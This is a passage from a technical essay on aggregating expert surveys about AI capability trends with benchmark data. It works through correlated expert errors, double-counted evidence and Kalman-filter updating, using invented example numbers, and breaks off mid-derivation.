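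Experts on AI can share errors because they read the same papers, use the same systems and argue with one another. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the similar example of financial consultants who base their advice on the same dataset. The survey itself can also create a shared error. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours would involve generative AI, it told every respondent that the current figure was 2%, but a later version of the source study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the figure respondents saw but only 4.4 times the revised one. Surveying more people would not have corrected this error.

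To see the effect on the average, suppose that each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

r = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not depend on n. The running example uses two invented values, a standard deviation of 6 points per year for each expert's error and a ρ of 0.25.

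| Number of experts | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.25 | Number of independent experts with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 0.12 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The variance cannot fall below 9, however many experts take part, and the running example uses r = 9. A panel of 300 gives about the same variance as four independent experts. Increasing the panel from 30 to 300 costs ten times as much and lowers the variance by 0.8.

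Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this kind of limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources gives the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. With positive dependence, the loss of precision can be very large, and the value of each further source can fall very quickly. In the simple case above, n experts are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent experts, a number that approaches 1/ρ as n grows. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same bound of 1/ρ for experts who give probabilities of an event.

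So the correlation matters more than the size of the panel. If ρ were 0.1 instead of 0.25, 30 experts would give a variance of 4.7, about half of what 300 experts give at 0.25. An organiser with a fixed budget would do better to recruit experts who think differently from each other than to make the panel larger.

It is less clear where to find them. LEAP's experts come from four professional groups, but Murphy and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the groups in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. This agreement could mean either that the groups share an error or that they are all roughly right.

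Results that arrive after the forecasts are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the November and December 2025 wave, reports that benchmark performance outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. If their errors were independent and unbiased, about as many forecasters should have been too high as too low. One such episode indicates that ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, is above zero, but it isn't enough to determine whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.5, and the choice has large consequences. Winkler's 1981 paper, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence among its sources.

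### Why disagreement is a poor measure of error

The usual way to estimate r from one wave of answers is to divide their variance by n, but this gives too low a value when experts share part of their error. The shared part moves every answer by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. In the example, the expected variance of the answers is σ²(1 − ρ) = 27. Dividing by 300 gives 0.09, and so a standard error of 0.3 points per year, which is a tenth of the true standard deviation of the panel's average, 3.0.

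Using the variance of the answers without dividing does not help, since 27 is three times too large for the average. Disagreement also measures only the part of the error that averaging removes, so a panel could agree perfectly and be badly wrong.

LEAP experts also report how uncertain they are. Murphy and colleagues pooled the individual distributions and split the total variance into the average variance within each expert's distribution and the variance between the experts' central forecasts. Across all the questions that allowed this split, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%. For the share of work hours in 2030, the total standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and the two components correspond to standard deviations of about 16 points for individual uncertainty and 15 for disagreement.

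These figures allow a rough check of the experts' calibration. If experts are well calibrated, the variance each reports should on average equal the variance of that expert's actual error, σ². Disagreement should be σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller whenever errors are positively correlated. Errors in forecasts of 2030 must be correlated, because the same surprises will affect every panelist. Yet disagreement in LEAP is very slightly larger than the reported variance, probably because many experts' ranges are too narrow. If ρ were 0.25, calibrated experts would have to report about 40% more variance than they do. The 40% should not be used as a correction, because this argument treats an average over many questions as if it described a single one and depends on the curves that the researchers fitted to people's answers.

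An expert's range for 2030 also includes uncertainty about future changes in the trend, which the state equation already covers through q. The measurement variance r should include only the error in the expert's estimate of today's trend. Setting r from the full width of the range would count the uncertainty about future changes twice.

Neither kind of spread gives r. A forecaster can estimate it by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, over enough questions to separate the shared error from individual errors. LEAP's first short-range questions have only recently reached their resolution dates. Part of the shared error may also persist from one survey wave to the next, in which case r alone cannot describe it.

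### Evidence that arrives twice

The derivation of r assumes that the experts' errors are related to one another but unrelated to everything else the forecaster knows. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the theory, lists information shared by the expert and the decision-maker as a further problem. In AI forecasting, they share a great deal. A forecaster usually estimates the trend from benchmark data before looking at any survey, and the experts have seen the same data.

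*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, compares the writer's forecasts for 2026 with METR's trend. The record time horizon at 50% success was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. An expert who starts from that calculation and adjusts it a little is mostly repeating METR's data. LEAP encourages this by printing the latest results above its questions.

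Suppose, with invented numbers, that benchmark data put the trend at 12 points per year with an error variance of 9. The experts' own knowledge, such as what their laboratories are working on, would by itself suggest 6, also with an error variance of 9. They weight the two equally and answer 9. This is the best estimate they can make from this evidence, and its error variance is 4.5.

A forecaster who believes that the benchmark estimate and the survey are independent will combine 12 and 9. The survey has half the variance and so gets twice the weight, which gives 10, with an apparent variance of 3. But the survey answers already draw on the benchmarks, so the benchmarks are counted twice and make up two-thirds of the result. The true variance is 5, compared with 4.5 for the survey alone, so combining the two has made the estimate worse, although the forecaster believes it is considerably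 better.

One remedy is to include the covariance between the two errors in the model. Half of the benchmark error passes into the experts' answer, so the covariance is 4.5. The best weights are then zero for the benchmark estimate and one for the survey, which gives 9 again. The other remedy is to subtract the benchmarks' contribution from the experts' answer. Half of the benchmark estimate of 12 accounts for 6 of the experts' 9 points. The remaining 3 points are half of the estimate based on their independent knowledge, so that estimate is 6. The forecaster can then combine 12 and 6 as two separate readings, which also gives 9. Both methods require knowing how heavily the experts relied on the benchmarks.

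That share is hard to estimate. If the experts in the example had given the benchmarks a weight of 80%, they would have answered 10.8, and a forecaster who assumed 50% would infer that their independent estimate was 9.6 instead of 6. A forecaster could estimate the share from how far answers move when a new benchmark result appears and little else has happened. A survey could also show the latest results to a randomly chosen half of its panel and compare the two halves' answers. AI Impacts already divides its respondents at random to compare wordings, so this would not be difficult to organise.

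The forecaster must also decide how much weight to give the remaining, independent part. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers experts who start from a common prior and revise it using private information. If the benchmark trend is 8 and the average expert says 9, the average revision is 1. The paper shows that when the private signals are independent, a forecaster may have to add up all the revisions, which for 300 experts would give a trend of 308. That figure is implausible for a capability index and is a sign of how far real panels are from independence. A more cautious rule multiplies the average revision by a factor that approaches √3 as the panel grows, which would give an estimate of about 9.7. This rule protects against the worst case under a condition that limits how much the experts' information can complement each other.

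LEAP publishes its results, and panelists can read them before the next wave, so their next answers will partly reflect the previous ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes earlier work on the same problem in sensor networks, where estimators exchange estimates repeatedly and information returns to its source inside another estimator's estimate. An estimator that treats this information as new evidence counts some observations several times and becomes overconfident. In a survey, the last wave's published median should be treated, like the benchmark results, as something the experts have already seen, and only the part of a new answer that neither predicts should count as new.

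## The update cycle, step by step

After turning a survey into a reading of the trend, the forecaster combines it with what earlier surveys showed. The standard procedure is the Kalman filter, which was published in 1960 and soon helped guide the Apollo missions, as Nash recounts. The filter revises its estimate of a changing quantity each time an observation arrives. It is exact when the model is linear and the errors are normally distributed. It needs very little memory because the latest estimate and its variance summarise everything the earlier surveys contributed.

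### Predict, then update

Suppose that after the last survey the estimate of the trend is m, with variance P. The forecaster first brings this belief up to date. As before, a random walk leaves the best guess at m and raises the variance over Δ years to

P⁻ = P + qΔ.

The minus sign marks a value from just before the new survey arrives. Δ is the actual time between surveys, so the surveys need not be evenly spaced.

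Then the forecaster uses the new reading y. The innovation is the gap between the reading and the prediction, y − m. The estimate moves by a share K of that gap, and K is called the gain:

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r)

new estimate = m + K(y − m)

new variance = (1 − K)P⁻.

If the old belief is much less certain than the survey, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the survey result. If the survey is much noisier than the old belief, K is close to 0 and the estimate hardly moves.

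These formulas come from multiplying two normal densities. Before the survey, the probability density of the trend g is proportional to exp[−(g − m)²/(2P⁻)]. If the trend is g, the density of the reading y is proportional to exp[−(y − g)²/(2r)]. Bayes' rule says that the density of g after the survey is proportional to the product of the two. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum is −½ times

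(g − m)²/P⁻ + (y − g)²/r = (1/P⁻ + 1/r)g² − 2(m/P⁻ + y/r)g + terms without g.

This is a quadratic in g, so the result is another normal density. The coefficient of g² is 1 divided by the new variance, which gives

new variance = 1/(1/P⁻ + 1/r) = P⁻r/(P⁻ + r) = (1 − K)P⁻.

The centre of the density is the value of g at which the quadratic is smallest:

(rm + P⁻y)/(P⁻ + r) = m + K(y − m).

This is the same rule as for the two luggage scales, with the old belief as one of the scales. Because the new belief is also normal, the forecaster can use it directly in the next predict step. If the errors are not normal, the filter is no longer guaranteed to be the best possible method, but Nash notes that it still has the smallest error variance of any linear unbiased rule.

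### Three surveys

The running example uses invented values, with a starting belief of 8 points per year, a variance of 36, q = 4 and r = 9. The first survey arrives immediately, so the variance has no time to grow. The gain is 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8 and the innovation is 12 − 8 = 4, so the estimate rises by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

| Survey | Reading | Variance before | Gain | Estimate after | Variance after |
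|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 | 36 | 0.80 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| One year later | 14 | 11.2 | 0.55 | 12.75 | 4.99 |
| Two years later | 13 | 8.99 | 0.50 | 12.88 | 4.50 |

The gain falls because the belief is more precise before each survey than it was before the last one. Before the first survey, the belief's variance was four times the survey's. By the third, the belief and the survey were about equally precise, so the estimate moved about halfway to the reading. The gain will not fall to zero, because the trend moves every year and the old estimate goes out of date. With these numbers, the gain levels off just below 0.5. If the trend were fixed, the three gains would be 0.80, 0.44 and 0.31, and they would keep shrinking.

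The filter also gives older surveys less weight. The final estimate of 12.88 is a weighted average of the third survey (50%), the second (28%), the first (18%) and the starting belief (4%). If the trend were fixed, the three surveys would each get a weight of 31%, because a reading from two years ago would be as useful as one from today.

After the third survey, the 95% range for the trend has narrowed to about 8.7 to 17.0 points per year, from −3.8 to 19.8 at the start. The standard deviation of the forecast of the index five years ahead has fallen from 32.7 points to 16.7. About 60% of the remaining variance comes from future shifts in the trend.

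### When a survey is a surprise

None of the variance formulas contain y, so the forecaster could have filled in the last column of the table before sending out any questionnaires. This helps with planning, because the forecaster can see how much a survey will improve the estimate before anyone pays for it. But it also means that a surprising answer does not make the forecaster any less certain.

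Suppose the third survey had given 30 instead of 13. The innovation would be 17.2 points, against a standard deviation of 4.2 under the model, so a gap that large should occur about once in 20,000 surveys. The estimate would jump to 21.4, and its variance would still fall to 4.50. The 95% range would move from 6.9 to 18.6 before the survey to 17.2 to 25.5 after it, which is narrower and hardly overlaps with the old one. Most people would conclude that something was wrong with either the survey or the model, but the filter treats q and r as known, so it doesn't revise them however large the innovation is.

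One remedy is to estimate the variances as the surveys arrive. In a simple version, the forecaster multiplies every variance in the model by a common factor and revises that factor after each survey. If the evidence for the current variances is worth n surveys, the factor is

(n + v²/S)/(n + 1),

where v is the innovation and S = P⁻ + r is its predicted variance. With n = 10, the reading of 30 gives a factor of 2.4 and raises the new variance from 4.5 to 10.9. The reading of 13, which was very close to the prediction, gives a factor of 0.91 and lowers the variance to 4.1.

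McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, use a more flexible version in which the factor itself drifts, so old evidence about it gradually loses weight. At each step, they divide the old variance by a discount factor between 0 and 1 instead of choosing q directly. After the third survey in the example, a discount factor of 0.5 would double the variance from 4.5 to 9.0, about the same effect as a q of 4.

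A common factor widens the interval after a surprise, but it leaves the estimate at 21.4. The other remedy is to assume that survey errors have heavy tails, so that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose 95% of surveys have the usual error variance of 9, and the other 5% are badly flawed, perhaps because of a confusing question, with an error variance of 225. After a reading of 30, there is a 97% probability that this survey is one of the flawed ones. The estimate then moves only from 12.8 to 13.7, and its standard deviation rises slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2.

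Changes in the trend could also be heavy-tailed. If the forecaster thinks the trend occasionally makes a large jump, a reading of 30 is a reason to move further towards the survey. One surprising reading cannot show whether the survey was bad or the trend jumped, but the next survey usually can. If the survey was bad, the next reading should return to about 13, and if the trend jumped, it should be near 30 again.

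### Surveys and benchmark results together

So far, the forecaster has learned about the trend only from surveys. Benchmark results keep arriving between them, and a filter can use both. Gabih and colleagues worked out how to do this for their investor, who watches a stock continuously and hears from experts on set dates. In the notation used here, the return on the stock over a short time dt is

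dR = g dt + σ dW,

where g is the hidden growth rate, W is a random walk independent of the one that moves g, and σ sets how much returns fluctuate around the trend. An expert opinion is a reading y = g + e with variance r, as before.

Take an investor who ignores the returns. Between an opinion at time t_k and a later time t, the variance follows the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck formula given earlier, and the estimate drifts towards the long-run value δ at speed α:

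m(t) = e^(−α(t − t_k)) m(t_k) + (1 − e^(−α(t − t_k)))δ.

When the next opinion arrives, the investor computes

λ = r/(P⁻ + r), new estimate = λm⁻ + (1 − λ)y, new variance = λP⁻,

where m⁻ is the estimate just before the opinion. Since λ is 1 − K, this is the Kalman update. As α approaches zero, the variance after a gap of Δ years becomes P + β²Δ, which is the predict step for a random walk.

An investor who also uses the returns has something to learn at every moment. Between opinions, the estimate and variance now follow

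dm = α(δ − m)dt + (P/σ²)(dR − m dt)

dP/dt = β² − 2αP − P²/σ².

The term dR − m dt is the innovation over an instant, and P/σ² is its gain. In the second equation, new shifts in the trend add β² to the variance per year, the pull towards δ removes 2αP, and the returns remove P²/σ². The equation has an exact solution:

P(t) = −ασ² + C₀(C₁ + C₂E)/(C₁ − C₂E),

where E = e^(−2C₀(t − t_k)/σ²), C₀ = σ√(α²σ² + β²), C₁ = P(t_k) + ασ² + C₀ and C₂ = P(t_k) + ασ² − C₀. When an opinion arrives, the investor applies the same update as before.

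Gabih and colleagues prove that using both returns and opinions never leaves more variance than using either alone. The first comparison is between an investor who uses both and one who uses only opinions. Both receive an opinion at the start and have the same variance after it. From then on, the returns add the term −P²/σ² to the rate of change of the first investor's variance, so it can't rise above the second's. At the next opinion, each variance P⁻ becomes P⁻r/(P⁻ + r). This expression increases with P⁻, so the first investor's variance still can't be the larger one after the update. The same argument applies to every later interval.

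Between opinions, the variance of an investor who uses only returns follows the same equation as that of an investor who also hears expert opinions, and two solutions of that equation never cross. Each opinion lowers the variance of the investor who hears it and leaves the other's unchanged.

For AI, the rise in a capability index replaces the stock's return. Suppose the index's yearly rise varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points (again an invented number), so σ² = 9. With α = 0 and the other values from the running example, the variances at the three survey dates, just after any survey, are as follows.

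| Date | Surveys only | Benchmarks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.2 | 36 | 7.2 |
| One year later | 4.99 | 8.78 | 3.70 |
| Two years later | 4.50 | 6.63 | 3.33 |

Adding the benchmarks lowers the final variance by about a quarter, and adding the surveys to the benchmarks halves it. This gain depends on the experts' errors being unrelated to the noise in the index. If the panel has read the benchmark results before answering, the proof does not apply, and combining the two sources can make the estimate worse, as in the earlier example.

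The analogy with stocks is loose in other ways too. A stock has a price at every moment of the trading day, whereas index records come in occasional jumps. The investor also observes the price exactly, and a random rise in it stays in the price, but an index score contains measurement error that does not carry over to the next model. If one record is 2 points too high, measured growth is 2 points too high up to that record and 2 points too low after it. The equations above would treat these as two unrelated surprises. A forecaster can avoid this by tracking the level of the index as a second hidden quantity alongside the trend. Epoch AI's scores for old models also change, unlike past stock prices.

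*Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization for Multivariate Stock Returns* (Sass, Westphal and Wunderlich, 2016) extends the model to several stocks and allows an expert to estimate the difference between two growth rates without estimating either one. This could be useful for AI forecasts, since an expert may be fairly sure that coding ability is improving faster than scientific reasoning but have little idea how fast either is improving.

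### Other ways to combine forecasts

Statisticians and economists have other methods for this kind of problem. One of the main differences between these methods is how much information they require about the experts' past accuracy.

Entropic tilting needs no track record at all. The forecaster starts with a baseline distribution p(x) for some quantity x and requires the final distribution to agree with the experts in certain respects, such as the mean. Many distributions would satisfy this requirement. Tilting picks the one closest to the baseline, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, show that the solution, if one exists, always has the form

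f(x) ∝ p(x) exp(τs(x)),

where s(x) is the feature whose average the experts supply, and τ is a number chosen so that the average comes out right.

Tilting the starting belief of 8 ± 6 to a survey mean of 12 gives 12 ± 6, while the Kalman filter gives 11.2 ± 2.7. Tilting sets the mean to the experts' value and leaves the spread unchanged, because the forecaster imposes that value as a condition instead of treating it as a noisy observation. If the forecaster also imposes the survey's variance of 9, the result is 12 ± 3 and no longer depends on the starting belief. Tilting therefore suits cases in which the forecaster trusts the experts on one point and the baseline on everything else.

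Tilting also works with quantiles, the form in which LEAP collects many of its forecasts. Suppose the experts put a 25% chance on a trend below 10 and a 25% chance on one above 14, while the baseline gives these regions 63% and 16%. Tilting multiplies the density below 10 by 0.40, the density above 14 by 1.58 and the density in between by 2.37, and does not change the shape within each region. The resulting density matches the experts' probabilities, but it has sudden steps at 10 and 14, which few experts would believe in.

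Tallman and West also suggest using the divergence to check how much the experts disagree with the baseline. They convert it into the probability that an observer would give the tilted distribution after seeing a typical draw from it, having started at 50:50 between that distribution and the baseline. Moving the mean from 8 to 12 gives about 56%, so the experts and the baseline hardly disagree. Moving it from 12.75 to 30, as in the surprising survey, gives nearly 100%. With a plain Kalman filter, the forecaster has to look at the innovations to notice such a disagreement.

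Nash's proposed method requires a record of each person's past errors. He uses each person's average squared error as their variance, then feeds the forecasts into the update step one at a time. He omits the predict step because everyone is forecasting the same thing at the same moment. His procedure could therefore run before the filter in this section, to combine a panel's answers into a single reading.

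Nash tested the filter on 326,238 forecasts of twelve American economic variables. It beat a plain average overall. With all forecasters included, it also beat the rival weighting rule one to three quarters ahead, but did worse than that rule four and five quarters ahead. When Nash kept only the ten best forecasters, the plain average did better than the filter. People of similar skill deserve similar weights, and weights estimated from a short record differ mostly by luck. AI panels risk the same problem because their members have few resolved forecasts so far. Correlated errors are another problem, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that they are significant in the survey Nash used.

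Satopää and colleagues tackle a difficulty that Nash's method does not, which is that experts answer at different times and rarely come back. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, studied 2,365 forecasters who gave probabilities for 166 geopolitical events. On a typical question, most people made a single forecast and never updated it. The model works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a probability. The hidden state X is the log-odds that someone with all the available information would give, and it changes from day to day:

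X(t) = γX(t − 1) + w

Y = bX(t) + v.

Y is one person's forecast in log-odds, w and v are random errors, and γ lets the state drift towards certainty as the deadline approaches. People fall into five groups by self-rated expertise, and the multiplier b measures the bias of the person's group. A group with b below 1 is underconfident. If b is 0.5, for example, a forecast of 70% corresponds to a fully informed probability of 84%. On a day with no forecasts, the Kalman filter predicts but skips the update.

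The forecasts alone cannot determine b, because doubling every b and halving every X would give the same answers. The researchers therefore fixed one group's multiplier, fitted the model, and then used resolved events to find the scale that made the probabilities most accurate. They tested the result on questions left out of the fitting, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). *Probability aggregation in time-series* reports an average daily score of 0.096, compared with 0.100 for a similar model without bias correction and 0.111 for a moving average that favours recent forecasts. These differences are small compared with how much scores varied between questions.

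All five groups were underconfident, the self-described experts least so. A group of well-calibrated people who each know part of the story will, on average, give probabilities too close to 50%, so the individuals were not necessarily too cautious. The researchers could correct for this because the questions stayed open for 418 days at most, which let them check the answers. Forecasts from a panel on AI in 2030 can't be checked for years. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent after allowing for group bias, and the researchers have to refit it whenever a new forecast arrives.

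Bayesian predictive synthesis, which McAlinn and West extended to forecasts made repeatedly over time, asks the most of the data. Each expert supplies a full probability distribution for some outcome, such as next quarter's inflation. The forecaster treats these distributions as evidence and relates them to the outcome through a regression. Imagine drawing one value x_j from each expert's distribution. The outcome is then

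θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ_J x_J + error.

The intercept θ₀ corrects for bias, and the other coefficients set the experts' weights. All the coefficients follow random walks, so an expert whose forecasts improve can gain weight over time. The weights also depend on how strongly the forecaster expects the experts' forecasts to be correlated, so two experts who always agree do not count as two independent sources.

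The width of the final forecast depends on the uncertainty the experts report. If expert j reports a variance H_j, the combined variance for given coefficients θ_j is the error variance plus the sum of θ_j²H_j. With two experts, weights of 0.5 each, an error variance of 4 and reported variances of 9, the combined variance is 8.5. If both experts double their reported variances, it rises to 13. A Kalman filter with a fixed r would produce the same variance in both cases.

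*Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) notes that the distributions can come from human experts, although most applications have used statistical models. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) extends the approach to quantiles. Fitting the regression requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, but nobody observes the underlying trend in AI capability. A forecaster could instead use the level of an index at the end of each year as the outcome. With ten experts, the regression has eleven coefficients, so it would take eleven years to collect even one outcome per coefficient.

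## How far uncertainty falls, and where it stops

If the yearly surveys in the three-survey example continued, the variance after each one would fall from 4.50 to 4.37, 4.34 and 4.33, then level off at 4.32. In this steady state, as engineers call it, each survey removes as much variance as a year of drift adds, so the variance rises between surveys and returns to 4.32 after each one.

### The top and bottom of the cycle

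Let U be the variance just before a survey and L the variance just after it. In the steady state, both are the same in every cycle. The drift between surveys adds qΔ, so

U = L + qΔ.

The survey then reduces the variance by the usual update, so

L = Ur/(U + r).

Putting the second equation into the first and multiplying by U + r gives

U² − qΔU − qΔr = 0.

This has one negative root, which cannot be a variance. The other root is

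U = ½(qΔ + √((qΔ)² + 4qΔr)), and then L = U − qΔ.

With the invented values q = 4, r = 9 and one survey a year, U is 8.32 and L is 4.32. The standard deviation of the trend is therefore 2.9 points per year just before each survey and 2.1 just after.

In the steady state, L equals the gain times r, and the gain is 0.48. The estimate after each survey is therefore as precise as the average of 1/0.48, or about 2.1, independent surveys taken on the same day. Twenty years of surveys give the forecaster about as much information about today's trend as two surveys taken now. Better surveys lower the variance just after each survey, but they cannot bring the variance just before the next one below 4, because it would rise from 0 to 4 over the year even if each survey measured the trend perfectly.

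Gabih and colleagues derived the same two limits in 2014 for a trend that a long-run value pulls back. Write V for the ceiling β²/(2α), which the variance would approach without any surveys, and d for e^(−2αΔ). Their U is the positive root of

U² − (1 − d)(V − r)U − (1 − d)Vr = 0.

As the pull α weakens, 1 − d approaches 2αΔ. Then (1 − d)V approaches β²Δ, which is qΔ in the random walk, and (1 − d)r approaches zero. The equation becomes the one above, so the random walk is the limiting case of their result. With α = 0.2, as in the earlier examples, the variance moves between 3.46 and 5.61. The pull lowers both values, but only a forecaster who knows the long-run value gets this improvement.

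Their result also covers a forecaster who watches benchmark results between surveys. Suppose again that the index's yearly rise varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Without a pull, the variance settles at 6.0 with benchmarks alone. Adding yearly surveys makes it cycle between 3.27 and 5.14, provided that the two sources have unrelated errors. No such simple formula exists for a forecaster who tracks several trends at once. Sass and colleagues simulated three stocks with monthly expert opinions, and the same sawtooth pattern appeared within a year. They also found conditions under which the variances do not settle into such a regular pattern.

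### Three or four surveys do most of the work

If the variance after one survey is P, the variance after the next is

(P + qΔ)r/(P + qΔ + r).

Near the limit, the slope of this expression is the share of the remaining distance left after each survey. At P = L the slope is r²/(U + r)², which equals (L/U)². In the running example that is 0.27, so each survey removes almost three-quarters of the distance. From any starting point, each survey multiplies the ratio (P − L)/(P + U) by exactly (L/U)². In the example, the variance is 4% above its limit after the third survey and 1% above after the fourth.

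The starting belief hardly matters after four surveys. A forecaster who began with a standard deviation of 60 points per year would then have a variance of 4.39, compared with 4.37 for one who began with 6. A forecaster who began by knowing the trend exactly would approach the same limit from below, becoming less certain as the surveys came in, with a variance of 0 after the first, 2.77 after the second and 3.86 after the third.

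The convergence is fast because the trend moves so much that old information soon expires. With q = 1, each survey would leave about half of the distance. With q = 0, the trend is fixed and there is no limit above zero to converge to. Precisions simply add up, so after n surveys the variance is

1/(1/36 + n/9),

which soon becomes close to r/n.

| Number of yearly surveys | Variance if the trend is fixed | Variance if q = 4 |
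|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 4.34 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 4.32 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 4.32 |

The middle column is misleading if the trend actually wanders. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend gives all thirty surveys almost the same weight, and so estimates the average trend over the last thirty years. The formula gives this estimate a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the forecaster doesn't realize that using more data has made the estimate of today's trend worse. If q is really 4, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 6.2, which is slightly worse than the starting belief.

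Fast convergence also lets a forecaster recover quickly from a gap between surveys. Over a six-year gap, like the one between AI Impacts' first two surveys, the invented drift would raise the variance from 4.32 to 28.3. One new survey would lower it to 6.8, and two more yearly surveys would bring it close to its usual cycle.

### Asking more often

Since a year of drift undoes each survey's work, an obvious remedy is to survey more often. If the error variance of each survey stays at 9, quarterly surveys lower the bottom of the cycle from 4.32 to 2.54 and the top from 8.32 to 3.54. Four times as many surveys therefore reduce the standard deviation just after a survey from 2.1 to 1.6. (A corollary in the 2014 paper describes both limits as decreasing in the interval Δ. This is a slip, since the same corollary correctly has them fall to zero as Δ does. They shrink when the interval gets shorter.)

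Gabih and colleagues also proved that the variance approaches zero as opinions become ever more frequent. A survey with error variance r reduces a variance of P by P²/(P + r). If P is 1 and r is 9, the reduction is 0.1. With daily surveys, drift adds only 0.011 between one survey and the next, so the variance keeps falling until each survey removes no more than drift adds, which happens at a variance of about 0.3. With hourly surveys, this balance would occur at a still lower variance. The proof requires the errors in the opinions to be independent and their variances to stay below some fixed bound. Without that bound, the extra surveys could become so inaccurate that they add almost nothing.

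Even when these conditions hold, uncertainty falls slowly. For short intervals, the variance just before and just after each survey is close to √(qrΔ). The standard deviation therefore falls with the fourth root of the interval, and halving the standard deviation takes sixteen times as many surveys. Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2018), in *Asymptotic Filter Behavior for High-Frequency Expert Opinions in a Market*, found the same rate for opinions that arrive at random times, which describes essays and interviews better than scheduled surveys. If an average of λ opinions arrive per year and λ is large enough, the expected variance is at most a constant divided by √λ. In the running example, that constant is √(qr) = 6 once the influence of the starting belief has faded.

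In the 2014 paper's main example, an investor who relies on ten expert opinions a year can expect to do as well as one who knows the stock's growth rate exactly but starts with only 43% as much money. The figure rises to 70% with 100 opinions a year, 88% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000. Getting 10,000 opinions a year means hearing from an expert more than once an hour, day and night, with each opinion's error independent of the others.

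If LEAP put the same question to its panel every day, most people would repeat yesterday's answer, and a few would stop replying. In *Diffusion Approximations for Expert Opinions in a Financial Market with Gaussian Drift*, Sass, Westphal and Wunderlich (2020) studied a more realistic case, in which opinions become less accurate as they become more frequent. They made each opinion's error variance proportional to the number of opinions per year, so an opinion from a quarterly survey has four times the error variance of one from a yearly survey. This limits how much anyone can learn in a year, however often they ask.

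To find where the variance settles, suppose that surveys are frequent and each one is very noisy. Since r is much larger than P, one survey removes about P²/r. There are 1/Δ surveys in a year, so together they remove P²/(rΔ), while drift adds q. These amounts balance when

P = √(q × r × Δ).

The product rΔ stays at 9 however short the interval becomes, so the variance approaches √(4 × 9) = 6. The table gives the bottom and top of the cycle for both cases.

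| Surveys per year | Each survey has r = 9 | r grows with the number of surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 to 8.32 | 4.32 to 8.32 |
| 4 | 2.54 to 3.54 | 5.52 to 6.52 |
| 12 | 1.57 to 1.91 | 5.84 to 6.17 |
| 52 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 5.96 to 6.04 |
| 365 | 0.31 to 0.32 | 5.99 to 6.01 |

In the right-hand column, the variance fluctuates less when surveys are more frequent, but its average falls only slightly, from 6.32 with yearly surveys to 6.02 with quarterly ones. The variance just after a survey is higher with quarterly surveys, because each one is noisier than a yearly survey and so reduces the variance less. No survey frequency can bring the average below 6.

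Sass and colleagues showed that the difference from this limit shrinks at least in proportion to the interval between surveys. They also showed that, in the limit, the forecaster has the same information as someone who watches a continuous process whose growth is the hidden trend plus noise. They call this process a continuous-time expert. It is mathematically identical to the noisy capability index in the earlier example, so benchmarks alone also bring the variance to 6.

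Surveying the same panel repeatedly is closer to the right-hand column. Suppose the panel's error lasts for about a year before new evidence replaces it. Twelve monthly surveys then share roughly the same error, so their average is about as accurate as a single survey, with an error variance of 9. A forecaster who treats the twelve as independent has to give each an error variance of 108 to get the same result, as the right-hand column does.

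Recruiting new people for each wave would not necessarily help. In the earlier example, 9 of the panel's 9.09 error variance comes from error that the experts share, and a new panel would repeat that error unless the experts' sources had changed since the previous wave.

This suggests that LEAP loses little for this purpose by changing its topic every month and returning to an old question after about nine months. Asking more often would be worth the money if the panel learned something substantial between waves, which could be checked. The monthly surveys would contain fresh information if answers changed by more than the panelists' usual month-to-month inconsistency and those changes predicted later results. In that case, the middle column would be too optimistic and the right-hand column too pessimistic.

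### When the forecaster has the wrong error variance

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the true r. A forecaster who treats the 300 correlated experts as independent would use an r of 0.12, which is about 75 times too small.

The filter's gain is then 0.97, so it moves the estimate nearly all the way to each new reading, as if the surveys had almost no error. The formula for L gives a variance of 0.117 after each survey, or a standard deviation of 0.34.

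The actual error is a different matter. After an update, the error in the estimate is (1 − K) times the old error plus the year's drift, and K times the survey's own error. If each wave has a fresh error with the true variance r, and the filter uses some gain K, right or wrong, the variance A of the actual error settles where

A = (1 − K)²(A + qΔ) + K²r.

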